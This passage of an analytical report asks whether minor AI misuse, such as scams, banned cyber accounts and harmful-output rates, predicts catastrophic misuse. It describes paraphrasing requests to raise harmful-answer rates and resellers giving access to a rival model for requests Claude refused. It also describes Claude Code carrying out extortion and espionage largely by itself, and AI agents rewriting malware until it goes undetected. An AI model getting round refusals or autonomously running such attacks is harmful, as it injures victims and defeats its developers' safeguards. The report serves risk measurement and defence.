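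Suppose the worst question in 100 has a *p* of one in a million, or 10^(−6), and the worst in 1,000 has a *p* of 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the scores follow a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in questions, to about −2.7 for the worst in 10,000 and −1.8 for the worst in 100,000. The worst question in 100,000 would therefore get the dangerous answer about one time in 60, although no question in the test of 1,000 had a *p* above one in 10,000.

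Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to 90,000 questions, almost a thousand times as many as in the smallest test. The average error for the worst question was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. Yet 72% of the forecasts were within tenfold, so a minority must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a lognormal curve fitted to all the scores. When they forecast how often questions would pass a chosen danger level, their method was off by about sixfold and the lognormal curve by a factor of thousands. As with terrorism and cyber losses, the choice of curve mattered a great deal, but here they could generate the missing data and see which curve was better.

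They did not test what happens when the questions change. Their forecasts assume that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release as in the test, but real attackers adapt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that small changes in wording can matter a great deal. They had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the most effective paraphrase raised the chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

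Angell and colleagues mainly wanted a more efficient way to measure the risk of each request. They began with 313 harmful requests and five openly available models, and used another model to judge the answers. When each model gave its single most likely answer, four of the five gave harmful answers to fewer than 2% of the requests. After 10,000 tries per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer ranged from 18% to 99.5%, depending on the model.

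Running each request 10,000 times takes a lot of computing, so the researchers used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe copy that often gives harmful answers, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the copy. If the copy gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as a thousandth. The estimates generally matched the 10,000-try results with 10 to 20 times fewer tries, and were least certain for the rarest answers.

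For requests not yet seen, they calculated the risk directly from the tested requests, without extending a fitted tail. If *F* is the share of tested requests with a risk at or below some level, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds that level is 1 − *F*^*n*. If one tested request in 1,000 exceeds the level, the chance for 1,000 new requests is 63%. They split 7,725 paraphrased requests at random, using 30% to forecast the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. This was a fairly easy test, because the forecast covered little more than twice as many requests as it was based on, and a random split puts paraphrases of the same request on both sides. The method also gives a zero probability of exceeding the highest risk found in testing.

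Both methods forecast what a model will output, not harm in the world. A dangerous answer leads to an attack only if it reaches someone who wants to carry one out, it adds to what that person already knew, and they succeed at everything else the attack requires. Suppose a developer correctly forecasts 1,000 dangerous answers a year. The expected rate of attacks is 0.1 a year if one in 10,000 answers leads to an attack, and 0.00001 a year if one in 100 million does. A better forecast of dangerous answers wouldn't narrow that range. The forecasts are still useful because, like a count of overfilled towers, they measure how often a particular barrier fails.

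### Severity ratings in the MIT AI Incident Tracker

Records of real AI incidents come closer to measuring harm in the world. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort about 1,600 entries from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. Each incident gets a separate severity rating for each type of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss or invasion of privacy. A ratio of minor to severe incidents calculated from these ratings could be misleading.

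The categories don't suit that purpose. The tracker's scale shares its origins with a five-level scale that MIT FutureTech, a research group, gave to experts in a survey. On that scale, a financial loss is "minor" from $10,000 to $1 million, "substantial" up to $100 million and "severe" up to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" begins at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level. For physical harm, "severe" runs from mass casualties up to a million deaths. The severe level therefore includes events on both sides of any sensible threshold for catastrophic misuse. Mylius, who built the tool, also cautions in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that a given level means different things for different types of harm.

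The ratings are also unreliable, which matters most for rare events. Mylius estimated from spot-checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from the one a person would give. Suppose that 5 of 1,500 incidents are truly severe and the tool wrongly raises 1% of the others to that level. The tool would then count about 20 severe incidents, three-quarters of them errors. People may not be much more reliable. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated ten incidents separately, and their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several AI models matched this low level of agreement.

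Even if every incident were rated correctly, the estimate of *α* would still depend on which incidents reach the database. On the financial scale, the minor and substantial levels each span a hundredfold range, so if *α* were 1, substantial losses should be a hundredth as common as minor ones. If journalists are ten times as likely to report a substantial loss, substantial losses will appear a tenth as common in the database, and an analyst will calculate an *α* of 0.5. An error of that size changed the forecast of billion-dollar frauds about 300-fold. Editors also sometimes group closely related events under a single entry, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

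The mix of incidents is also changing. In MIT AI Risk Initiative data, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, which would change the overall ratio even if severe misuse stayed the same. Only 567 of the 1,498 incidents in the tracker's 10 June 2026 export fell under "malicious actors" (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*).

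Giudici and colleagues use the ratings more cautiously. They rank the levels from less to more serious, without assuming any distance between them, and measure how unevenly severity is spread within each type of harm. Environmental harm is among the most concentrated types by their measures. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, an earlier view of the tracker, listed only one incident with direct environmental damage above the negligible level, and a category will look highly concentrated when nearly every incident has the lowest rating.

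The tracker shows what kinds of harm people report, but researchers can't use it to estimate the ratio of minor to catastrophic misuse. A bank's complete record of fraud losses in dollars would be much better for estimating a slope, though it would cover only theft from that bank's customers.

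## Spam, fraud and scams made with AI

The FBI collects complaints of online crime from across the United States, and in 2025 it began to report separately on those that involve AI. Almost none of this fraud is connected with mass killing. The exceptions involve money for weapons or stolen access.

### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. About 2% of the complaints (22,364) mentioned AI, and these accounted for about 4% of the losses ($893 million). Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. Some of these scams use fake videos of celebrities or chief executives, and others use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once.

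The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, compared with $21,000 for all complaints. About two-thirds of the gap arises because investment scams, which cost victims about $118,500 on average, make up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. The gap therefore doesn't mean that AI doubles what a scammer can steal.

The AI figures are probably much too low, because they depend on victims noticing the AI. Victims mentioned AI in 6% of complaints about investment scams but in only 0.4% of the 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing, the largest category. Someone may recognise a faked video of a celebrity, but nobody can reliably tell from one email whether a chatbot wrote it. On the other hand, some victims may blame AI for the work of a skilled human impersonator. The FBI therefore has no useful count of AI use in ordinary spam, and without earlier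 AI figures it can't measure a trend.

### What drives it

Many scams depend on long conversations, which AI has made cheap to run. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio used Anthropic's model Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas, which exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. If each worker sent one message a minute for eight hours a day, the studio would have needed roughly 350 people working every day to handle that many. It still hired real people for live video calls, and mixed about one real profile with every three fake ones.

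Scammers also have to reach their victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating agency. The scammers paid to show the advertisements to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent the men to the messaging app Telegram, where staff pressed them for larger and larger payments. Relying mainly on the scammers' own messages, OpenAI thinks the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but it couldn't verify the scammers' earnings. It concluded that the paid advertisements were a key reason the scam reached people, and that AI-written content alone did not seem decisive.

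Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for 74% of the AI-related losses in the FBI's data, compared with 54% of all losses. Victims can rarely reverse a cryptocurrency payment, but banks can sometimes recall a transfer.

Finally, as AI use grows, more scammers use it, but so do more people who want to check a suspicious message. Jack Stubbs, an investigator at OpenAI, has said that ChatGPT handles three times as many interactions about detecting scams as interactions with scammers, although the company can count only the scammers it recognises.

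### Fraud compared with mass-casualty attacks

Fraudsters and mass killers mostly differ in who they are, what they want, what skills they need and which barriers they face.

Large scams are businesses. The Cambodian operation had departments for lead generation, reception and supervision, and used ChatGPT to write daily reports estimating how much it could take from each victim. Some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. According to the FBI, organised criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams and force trafficked people to do the work. Neither the owners nor their captives have any obvious reason to move on to mass murder, which usually makes no money and leads to an enormous investigation.

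Fraud also needs different skills from catastrophic misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that criminals were adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. The dating-app studio used a small model from another company to suggest replies for its human workers. A model can write convincing romantic messages in Indonesian without being any help in making a pathogen, so scams could grow for years on models that pose no biological danger. Deceiving suppliers is one skill that does carry over. Anthropic describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to draft purchase enquiries that hid the final customer, and an attacker who needed restricted materials might do the same.

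Most of the barriers also differ. Scammers have to get past spam filters, app-store reviews, bank checks and suspicious victims. Someone planning a biological attack has to get past a model's refusals to help with weapons, and then make and spread the pathogen. The dating-app studio's instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. A safeguard that misses this kind of deception may still block a request for help with a pathogen. The main barrier they share is the need for an account with access to a model.

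If scams double next year, the likely causes are cheaper voice cloning, looser advertising rules or easier payments. None of these makes more people want to kill thousands, or gives them the means. A fall in scams would be equally uninformative about the risk of mass killing. Better AI could make both scams and mass killing easier, so the two might rise together over several years. But developers can test whether a model helps with weapons, and those tests are a much better guide to catastrophic risk than the number of scams.

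### Money for weapons

Fraud can contribute to mass killing by paying for weapons, and North Korea is the clearest case. Its government places skilled computer workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and collects their wages. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly by several governments, warns that this income funds the country's nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles.

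A typical worker lives in North Korea, China or Russia and registers on a freelance website with forged or borrowed identity documents. An accomplice may attend the job interview. If the employer sends a laptop, it goes to a "laptop farm" in a country such as the United States, where another accomplice keeps it running so that the worker can log in remotely and appear to be local. The employer pays into the bank account of a third party, who keeps a share and sends the rest abroad.

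AI mainly helps with the disguise. The alert lists clumsy machine translation as a warning sign, but adds that language models can now produce convincing profiles and messages. It also advises employers to look for video that seems manipulated or artificially generated. The FBI's annual report describes interviews in which the applicant's lips don't match the words, or a cough is heard with no matching movement on screen. The scheme still relies on human accomplices, real laptops and borrowed bank accounts. The US government warned employers about it in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

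Larger published sums come from hacking than from wages. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 countries, says that North Korea steals and fraudulently obtains billions of dollars for its weapons programmes. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025) reports the team's finding that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion between January and September 2025. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) reports that the US State Department later put the year's total at more than $2 billion. Outsiders can't trace each dollar to the weapons programmes, but even wages spent on fuel or food free other money for weapons.

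The link between fraud and weapons is therefore real but narrow. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so AI-assisted fraud adds money to a programme that already existed. That money would lead to mass deaths only if the government used the weapons, and fraud figures don't help predict that decision. The total number of scams is also a poor guide to North Korea's income, since the money from a Cambodian romance scam usually goes to other criminals.

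Fraud statistics miss most fake-worker schemes, because an employer who receives competent work may have no loss to report. The FBI received only 691 complaints about employment scams involving AI in 2025, with losses of almost $13 million, and it noted that the usual aim seemed to be access to company networks. A government worried about this source of money should count fake workers rather than fraud in general.

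### Stolen identities and access

A fake employee with a company login can also copy confidential data or steal cryptocurrency, according to the alert on North Korean workers. The job fraud is then a precursor of the larger crime. Many stolen details, however, lead only to more fraud. For example, OpenAI found scammers posing as law firms and the FBI's complaint centre to charge fraud victims for help recovering their money.

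People also use fraud to get access to AI models. Anthropic describes resellers that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, or use stolen API keys (codes that let software use a model). They sell this access to customers in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The dating-app studio used such resellers. So did a platform serving researchers, many of them virologists, which used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers intended harm, but somebody who did could buy access in the same way. Growth in this trade is therefore more worrying for mass-casualty risk than growth in romance scams.

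### Whether small harms can add up to a catastrophe

Fraud could also matter through its total effect on society. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. On the "decisive" route, an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI pursuing a destructive goal, causes the catastrophe. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust until even a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to serious harm. The philosopher Toby Ord instead views an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, not a combination of events that together are bad.

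Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in institutions, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets collapse, riots spread, and governments can't coordinate a response as regional conflicts grow into wars. In a story like this, scams would contribute mainly by making people distrust calls, messages and each other. Direct losses are a less plausible cause, since the $20.9 billion the FBI recorded is less than 0.1% of American annual output.

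How much harm accumulates depends on how quickly society repairs it. Suppose scams do 100 units of damage to public trust every year, and society repairs half of the existing damage each year. The damage levels off at 200 units, where repair matches the new damage. If society repairs only a tenth each year, the damage levels off at 1,000. A steady flow of scams therefore causes collapse only if society breaks down before the damage levels off. Kasirzadeh argues that the capacity to recover shrinks as disruptions in different parts of society reinforce each other.

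She considers the objection that this process is too complex to predict, and replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring. That is a good reason to collect data, but it isn't evidence for the hypothesis. She also leaves locating the critical thresholds to other research, so nobody can yet use her account to judge how close society is to one.

Her example also includes a cyberattack that blacks out three continents, which would be catastrophic misuse by itself. It therefore supports the plausible but weaker claim that earlier damage could make a large attack much worse, not that small harms could cause a catastrophe without a large event.

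Accumulation is also different from foreshadowing. Small harms can accumulate into a catastrophe if they occur faster than society recovers from them, while foreshadowing depends on whether minor and catastrophic misuse have the same causes. If fraud accumulates in this way, its total harm matters even if no scammer ever does anything worse, and preventing scams directly reduces the danger. But the total would still not indicate how likely a biological attack is.

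### What fraud data can measure

Fraud is useful for studying how quickly criminals adopt a new ability. In 2025, Anthropic found a Telegram bot that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers. By April 2026, the dating-app studio's personas were holding whole conversations by themselves. Two cases can't establish a general rate of adoption, especially since Anthropic publishes its most notable cases rather than typical ones. Scammers are also likely to adopt AI faster than people trying to build weapons, because a scammer can try a new model on a hundred victims and learn the same day which message worked, while a weapon can't be tested as quickly or easily.

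Fraud also provides evidence about how well account bans work. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam campaign in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations. Bans may achieve little if they don't effectively block new accounts. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform for researchers and worked with partners to take down its relay networks, the operator regained access within days. Anthropic also banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which was using Claude's answers to train its own models. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts.

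Companies would therefore learn more by recording how long banned operators take to return, and how much they spend doing it, than by counting bans. The results would be relevant to more dangerous users, who face many of the same account checks. But bans are better at stopping fraud than at stopping someone who wants information. The dating-app studio needed constant access to keep its conversations going, so every day offline would have disrupted its business. Someone who wants help with a weapon may need only a few good answers, and would still have them after being banned the next day.

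## From petty to severe cyber misuse

Among kinds of AI misuse, hacking is where minor and severe cases are most likely to share causes. A thief who wants one person's emails and a spy who wants a ministry's can both use stolen passwords, unpatched software and free tools, so a defence that stops one will often stop the other. Romance scams and biological weapons share almost no methods or defences. The evidence from hacking gives the common-cause claim some support for break-ins, but much less for the damage that follows, because attackers choose their targets.

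### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques grouped into 14 tactics, from scouting a target to doing the final damage. Together, the users used 482 techniques.

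Guru and colleagues then gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. They added these components because multiplying them would produce a score of zero whenever any component was zero. For example, someone who used Claude to write working malware with no known victim would score zero under multiplication. The drawback of adding is that the score measures how concerning a case is, not how likely the attack was to succeed.

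The share of users graded medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 560 of them used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, or going from one breached computer to others on the same network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users.

Mass-market methods such as phishing were about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk users, so knowing that a user has written phishing emails gives an investigator almost no information about how dangerous that user is. Some techniques used inside a breached network, such as extracting stored passwords, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk users as in the whole group. If 5% of users are in the highest-risk group, someone who uses one of those techniques has a 15–25% chance of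 being in it.

Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration distinguishes the most dangerous users better than technical skill does. Orchestration means building software around a model so that it can carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. One state-linked espionage team got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users employed.

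The evidence that orchestration matters a lot is weaker than the evidence that skill matters little. ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so Guru and colleagues couldn't count it across the 832 accounts, and their main example is the espionage team. The score also includes how much the model contributed, so an operation in which Claude did most of the work would score high almost by definition. It is still plausible that orchestration matters a lot, because a person whose software runs the attack can pursue dozens of victims at once.

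### Why banned accounts are not a random sample

The study by Guru and colleagues covers only users whom Anthropic noticed and banned, and who left enough detail to analyse. It might leave out people who disguised attacks as ordinary security testing, and it would leave out people who ran openly available models on their own computers. Nobody knows how many such people there are.

The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% could reflect a change in the company's detection during the year. Suppose that 900 low-risk users and 450 higher-risk users misuse a model in each half of the year. In the first half, the company detects and bans a third of each group, so 150 of its 450 bans, or 33%, involve higher-risk users. In the second half, it gets better at recognising serious attacks and bans five-sixths of the higher-risk users, but still a third of the others. Now 375 of its 675 bans, or 56%, involve higher-risk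 users, although the users haven't changed.

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also point to a change in what people asked for. Requests related to finding accounts inside a breached network rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes are in the expected direction but much smaller than the change in the grades. A cut-off can also exaggerate a moderate shift. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average needs to rise by only about 0.6 standard deviations to move the share above the cut-off from 33.5% to 56.1%. Most likely, risk did increase, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

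Later figures will be even harder to compare, because Anthropic has since adjusted its detectors to look for the highest-risk users. That change would probably raise the share of serious cases among its bans again, even if misuse stayed the same.

Neither explanation supports the claim that the ratio is stable. If misuse really became more serious, the ratio of low-risk to more dangerous users fell from about 2 to 1 in the first half of the year to about 0.8 to 1 in the second. If detection changed instead, the ratio mostly reflects how detection works. In both cases, multiplying the number of low-risk bans by a fixed fraction would have given a badly wrong estimate of the number of serious ones.

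### From phishing to a $6.3 billion theft

Four kinds of attack, from mildest to most severe, show what petty and severe hacking have in common. The first is commodity phishing for passwords, which takes little skill and doesn't target particular victims.

A single stolen password is usually worth little, but stolen passwords in bulk can enable much larger crimes. Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal who collected logins without phishing anyone. He downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access codes that developers had left in the code. He used these, along with codes stolen from a website where programmers share their work, to break into most of the organisations he is confirmed to have breached.

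In a more severe case from the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into organisations, steal their data and extort money from them. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the scheme affected at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions, and that the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

Like phishing, the scheme was meant to make money and depended on obtaining other people's logins. The difference was that, according to Anthropic (2025), the criminal had Claude Code carry out operations on the victims' networks instead of only giving advice. One person could therefore do what would previously have taken a team, and could choose victims with more to lose than a private individual. Even so, if all 17 victims had each paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million.

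In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a more serious operation, the espionage campaign whose organisers received the maximum risk score. According to SecureWorld's news report *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Claude Code did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

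Like the extortionist, the spies used Claude Code, which they connected to freely available security-testing tools. But they wanted information rather than a ransom, and they did less of the work themselves. Claude Code chose its next steps, exploited weaknesses and collected data, while its operators intervened at only a few points. Unlike an ordinary criminal, a state sponsor can also keep funding an operation that earns nothing.

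The most costly case is the theft of about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports Binance's own account of the attack.

1. In June, an engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets (the systems that hold its cryptocurrency) downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords. By then the hackers knew what he did and who else was on the team.
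2. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through interviews with a company that didn't exist. He met its supposed chief executive by video and then downloaded code that contained malware.
3. On 20 October, the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. Nine days later they used those systems to empty five wallets of one currency in four minutes. They went on withdrawing others for almost four hours.

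Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen money by 3 November, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. North Korea denies the accusation.

Most of the methods were old. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, listed the poisoned download, the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused logins, and said that "none of it required a model". The sham interview also resembles North Korea's remote-worker scheme in reverse, with a fake employer in place of a fake employee. Segal thinks the only new element was that the hackers used the victim's own AI tool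 against it. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether they could have reached the two developers without that tool.

The theft cost enough to pass the threshold for catastrophic misuse, if a hijacked AI tool makes it AI misuse. But it killed nobody, and most of the loss was money transferred from the victims to the thieves. A blackout that cost as much would destroy goods, halt work and endanger patients.

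Binance also said that it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. Those 57 near misses and one disaster don't establish a reliable ratio of the kind the accident pyramid assumes. With a single success on record, the attackers' underlying success rate could be anything from under 0.1% to about 9%, and they can change their approach after each failure. The June break-in was a much better warning than the count of stopped threats, because it exposed the team whose computers could move the money. Binance dealt with the infected laptop, but three months later the stolen information was still useful to the hackers.

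Segal points out that such warnings may never reach the employer, because an engineer who suspects that a job interview infected his computer would have to admit that he was looking for another job. He doesn't claim that this happened at Binance. The refinery workers at Texas City who kept quiet about accidents for fear of the consequences had a similar problem. Segal suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward.

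### Why severe attacks can predict petty ones

Ordinary phishing and the Binance theft differed less in how the attackers got in than in their targets and patience. Wright's distinction between the causes of an accident and the causes of its severity applies here. A stolen login can let an attacker into a corner shop or an exchange, and the loss depends on what the login gives access to. Hackers look for the logins worth billions, so poor security at small shops shows how easy break-ins are, but not how many attackers are targeting exchanges.

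Some methods have also spread from severe attacks to petty ones. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that the approach it first documented in the espionage campaign is now used by every class of attacker it investigates, including lone individuals. Free software now reproduces much of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that two people, described as undergraduates in Hunan, ran groups of AI agents against roughly 50 organisations. That is more targets than the state-sponsored campaign had a year earlier.

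Anthropic's notable cases don't show how common such attacks are, but they suggest that severe cyber misuse can foreshadow minor misuse, the reverse of what the pyramid predicts. In November 2025, an analyst would have learned more about what small-time hackers would soon be doing from one spy operation than from a thousand phishing emails.

### Criminal spill-over and state sabotage

Cyberattacks had caused very large harm before criminals had useful AI. Sometimes ordinary criminals hit a more important target than they intended, and sometimes states set out to do damage.

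The best-known example of criminal spill-over is the attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021. The pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. A criminal group called DarkSide locked the company's business computers and demanded a ransom. Colonial's chief executive later told the US Senate that the group got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, and it stayed shut for about five days. Drivers rushed to buy fuel, and many filling stations ran out. Colonial paid about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered roughly half of it.

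Petty crime could have foreshadowed this attack. The attackers were professional extortionists who wanted money and used the same methods they used on smaller companies. A second login check, which also stops most petty password theft, would probably have kept them out. When minor and severe attacks share motives, methods and defenses, it is reasonable to expect a stable ratio between them, so twice as many ransomware attacks should cause twice as many regional disruptions.

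The ratio of petty to severe attacks probably doesn't hold for the very worst ones, because criminals want to be paid and left alone. After its 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, the ransomware group DarkSide announced that it wanted money, not to cause problems for society, and within about a week it said it was closing. Extortionists have good reason to avoid a target that would draw the full attention of the US government, though they may not recognise one in time.

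The NotPetya attack of June 2017 was sabotage. Victims saw a ransom demand, but paying it couldn't restore their files. Attackers hid malware in an update to a Ukrainian tax program for businesses. The malware spread by itself between computers and soon reached the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military.

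A count of ransomware attacks would have been a misleading guide to the risk of NotPetya, which only looked like ransomware. The people behind it and their motive had nothing to do with petty crime. Neither growth in the ransomware business nor the arrest of every extortionist in Europe would have changed how likely Russia was to attack Ukraine. Earlier Russian operations were a far better sign of that risk, because hackers had already cut power to parts of Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016.

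Lesser attacks did show that defences were weak. NotPetya spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed 15 weeks earlier. Six weeks before NotPetya, a fast-spreading attack called WannaCry had disrupted British hospitals through the same flaw, which showed that many organisations hadn't installed the fix. WannaCry was not petty crime either, since the United States attributed it to North Korea. But installing the update after WannaCry would have protected a company against the next attack through that flaw, whoever was behind it. Updating would not have been enough against NotPetya, which also collected passwords and used them to reach computers without the flaw.

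Reducing petty crime could plausibly have reduced the chance of an attack like the one on Colonial Pipeline. Against NotPetya, only the security fixes that petty crime gives companies a reason to make would have helped. AI may weaken even that connection between petty and severe attacks. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking espionage operator whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected his malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. Recognising known malware stops many ordinary criminals, but it is a poor defence against someone who can replace the malware automatically.

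### Weaknesses in encryption

Danger can also come from a new capability that no criminal has yet used. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Both companies told the US government and are withholding their methods.

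They named no algorithms, so outsiders can't work out how much damage an attacker could do. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most widely used families of encryption (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British officials have confirmed that the discovery exists.

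The companies don't regard the weaknesses as an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses also don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, urged their operators to move to the new standards faster. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other government bodies said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their own systems but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

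No trend in petty crime would have revealed these weaknesses in encryption. Criminals rarely attack encryption because it is much easier to steal a password and log in. The Binance hackers, for example, used stolen credentials. A rise or fall in phishing therefore doesn't show whether the mathematics behind encryption is sound.

A clean record would have been just as misleading. According to the companies, the weaknesses have always existed, even in years when nobody is known to have used them. An insurer who had inspected decades of claims without finding one broken algorithm might have put the yearly rate close to zero. That estimate would have reflected how hard the weaknesses were to find, and they became much easier to find once models were good enough at mathematics. This is an abrupt change in *r*, the separate rate that small events don't help to estimate.

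The researchers found the weaknesses by testing unreleased models, whereas misuse reports cover older ones. None of the cyber cases in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and criminals who depend on public products will usually have weaker models than the laboratories do. But this gap offers little reassurance about states. Anthropic and OpenAI note that American companies aren't the only ones doing this research, and another laboratory might not announce what it finds.

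Tests don't always show how serious a discovery is, either. On 30 November Anthropic said its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers, but independent cryptographers judged it impractical. The weaknesses announced five days later are unrelated. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that researchers expect attacks to improve, and argues that being able to switch algorithms quickly matters more than trusting any one of them.

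### Small events worth counting

Texas City's managers needed to count overfilled towers rather than minor injuries. The cybersecurity equivalents of overfilled towers are small events or measurable delays on the way to a particular kind of severe attack.

| What to count | The disaster it could lead to | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions into industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations, pipelines and waterworks | Sabotage that cuts off power, fuel or water | Intruders who want access for later try to stay hidden |
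| Time from the disclosure of a software flaw to the first attack that uses it | Fast-spreading attacks such as NotPetya | It leaves out flaws that nobody has disclosed |
| Break-ins at software suppliers that open a way into their customers | One attack that reaches thousands of organisations | Most such intruders only want data to sell |
| Attacks that an AI system runs with little human help | Many severe attacks at once | ATT&CK has no category for them |
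| Share of important systems still using older encryption | Mass decryption or forgery | Many organisations don't know what encryption they use |

Counting incidents by hazard changes which ones look important. Anthropic reports that criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed they could remotely control the current to electric-car chargers in customers' homes. This would be one more extortion case in a tally of data thefts, but among the most interesting events of the year in a tally of intrusions into equipment that controls electricity, since many chargers switching at once could strain a local grid. The criminals may have been exaggerating to frighten the company into paying, so an investigator would need to check the claim before counting it.

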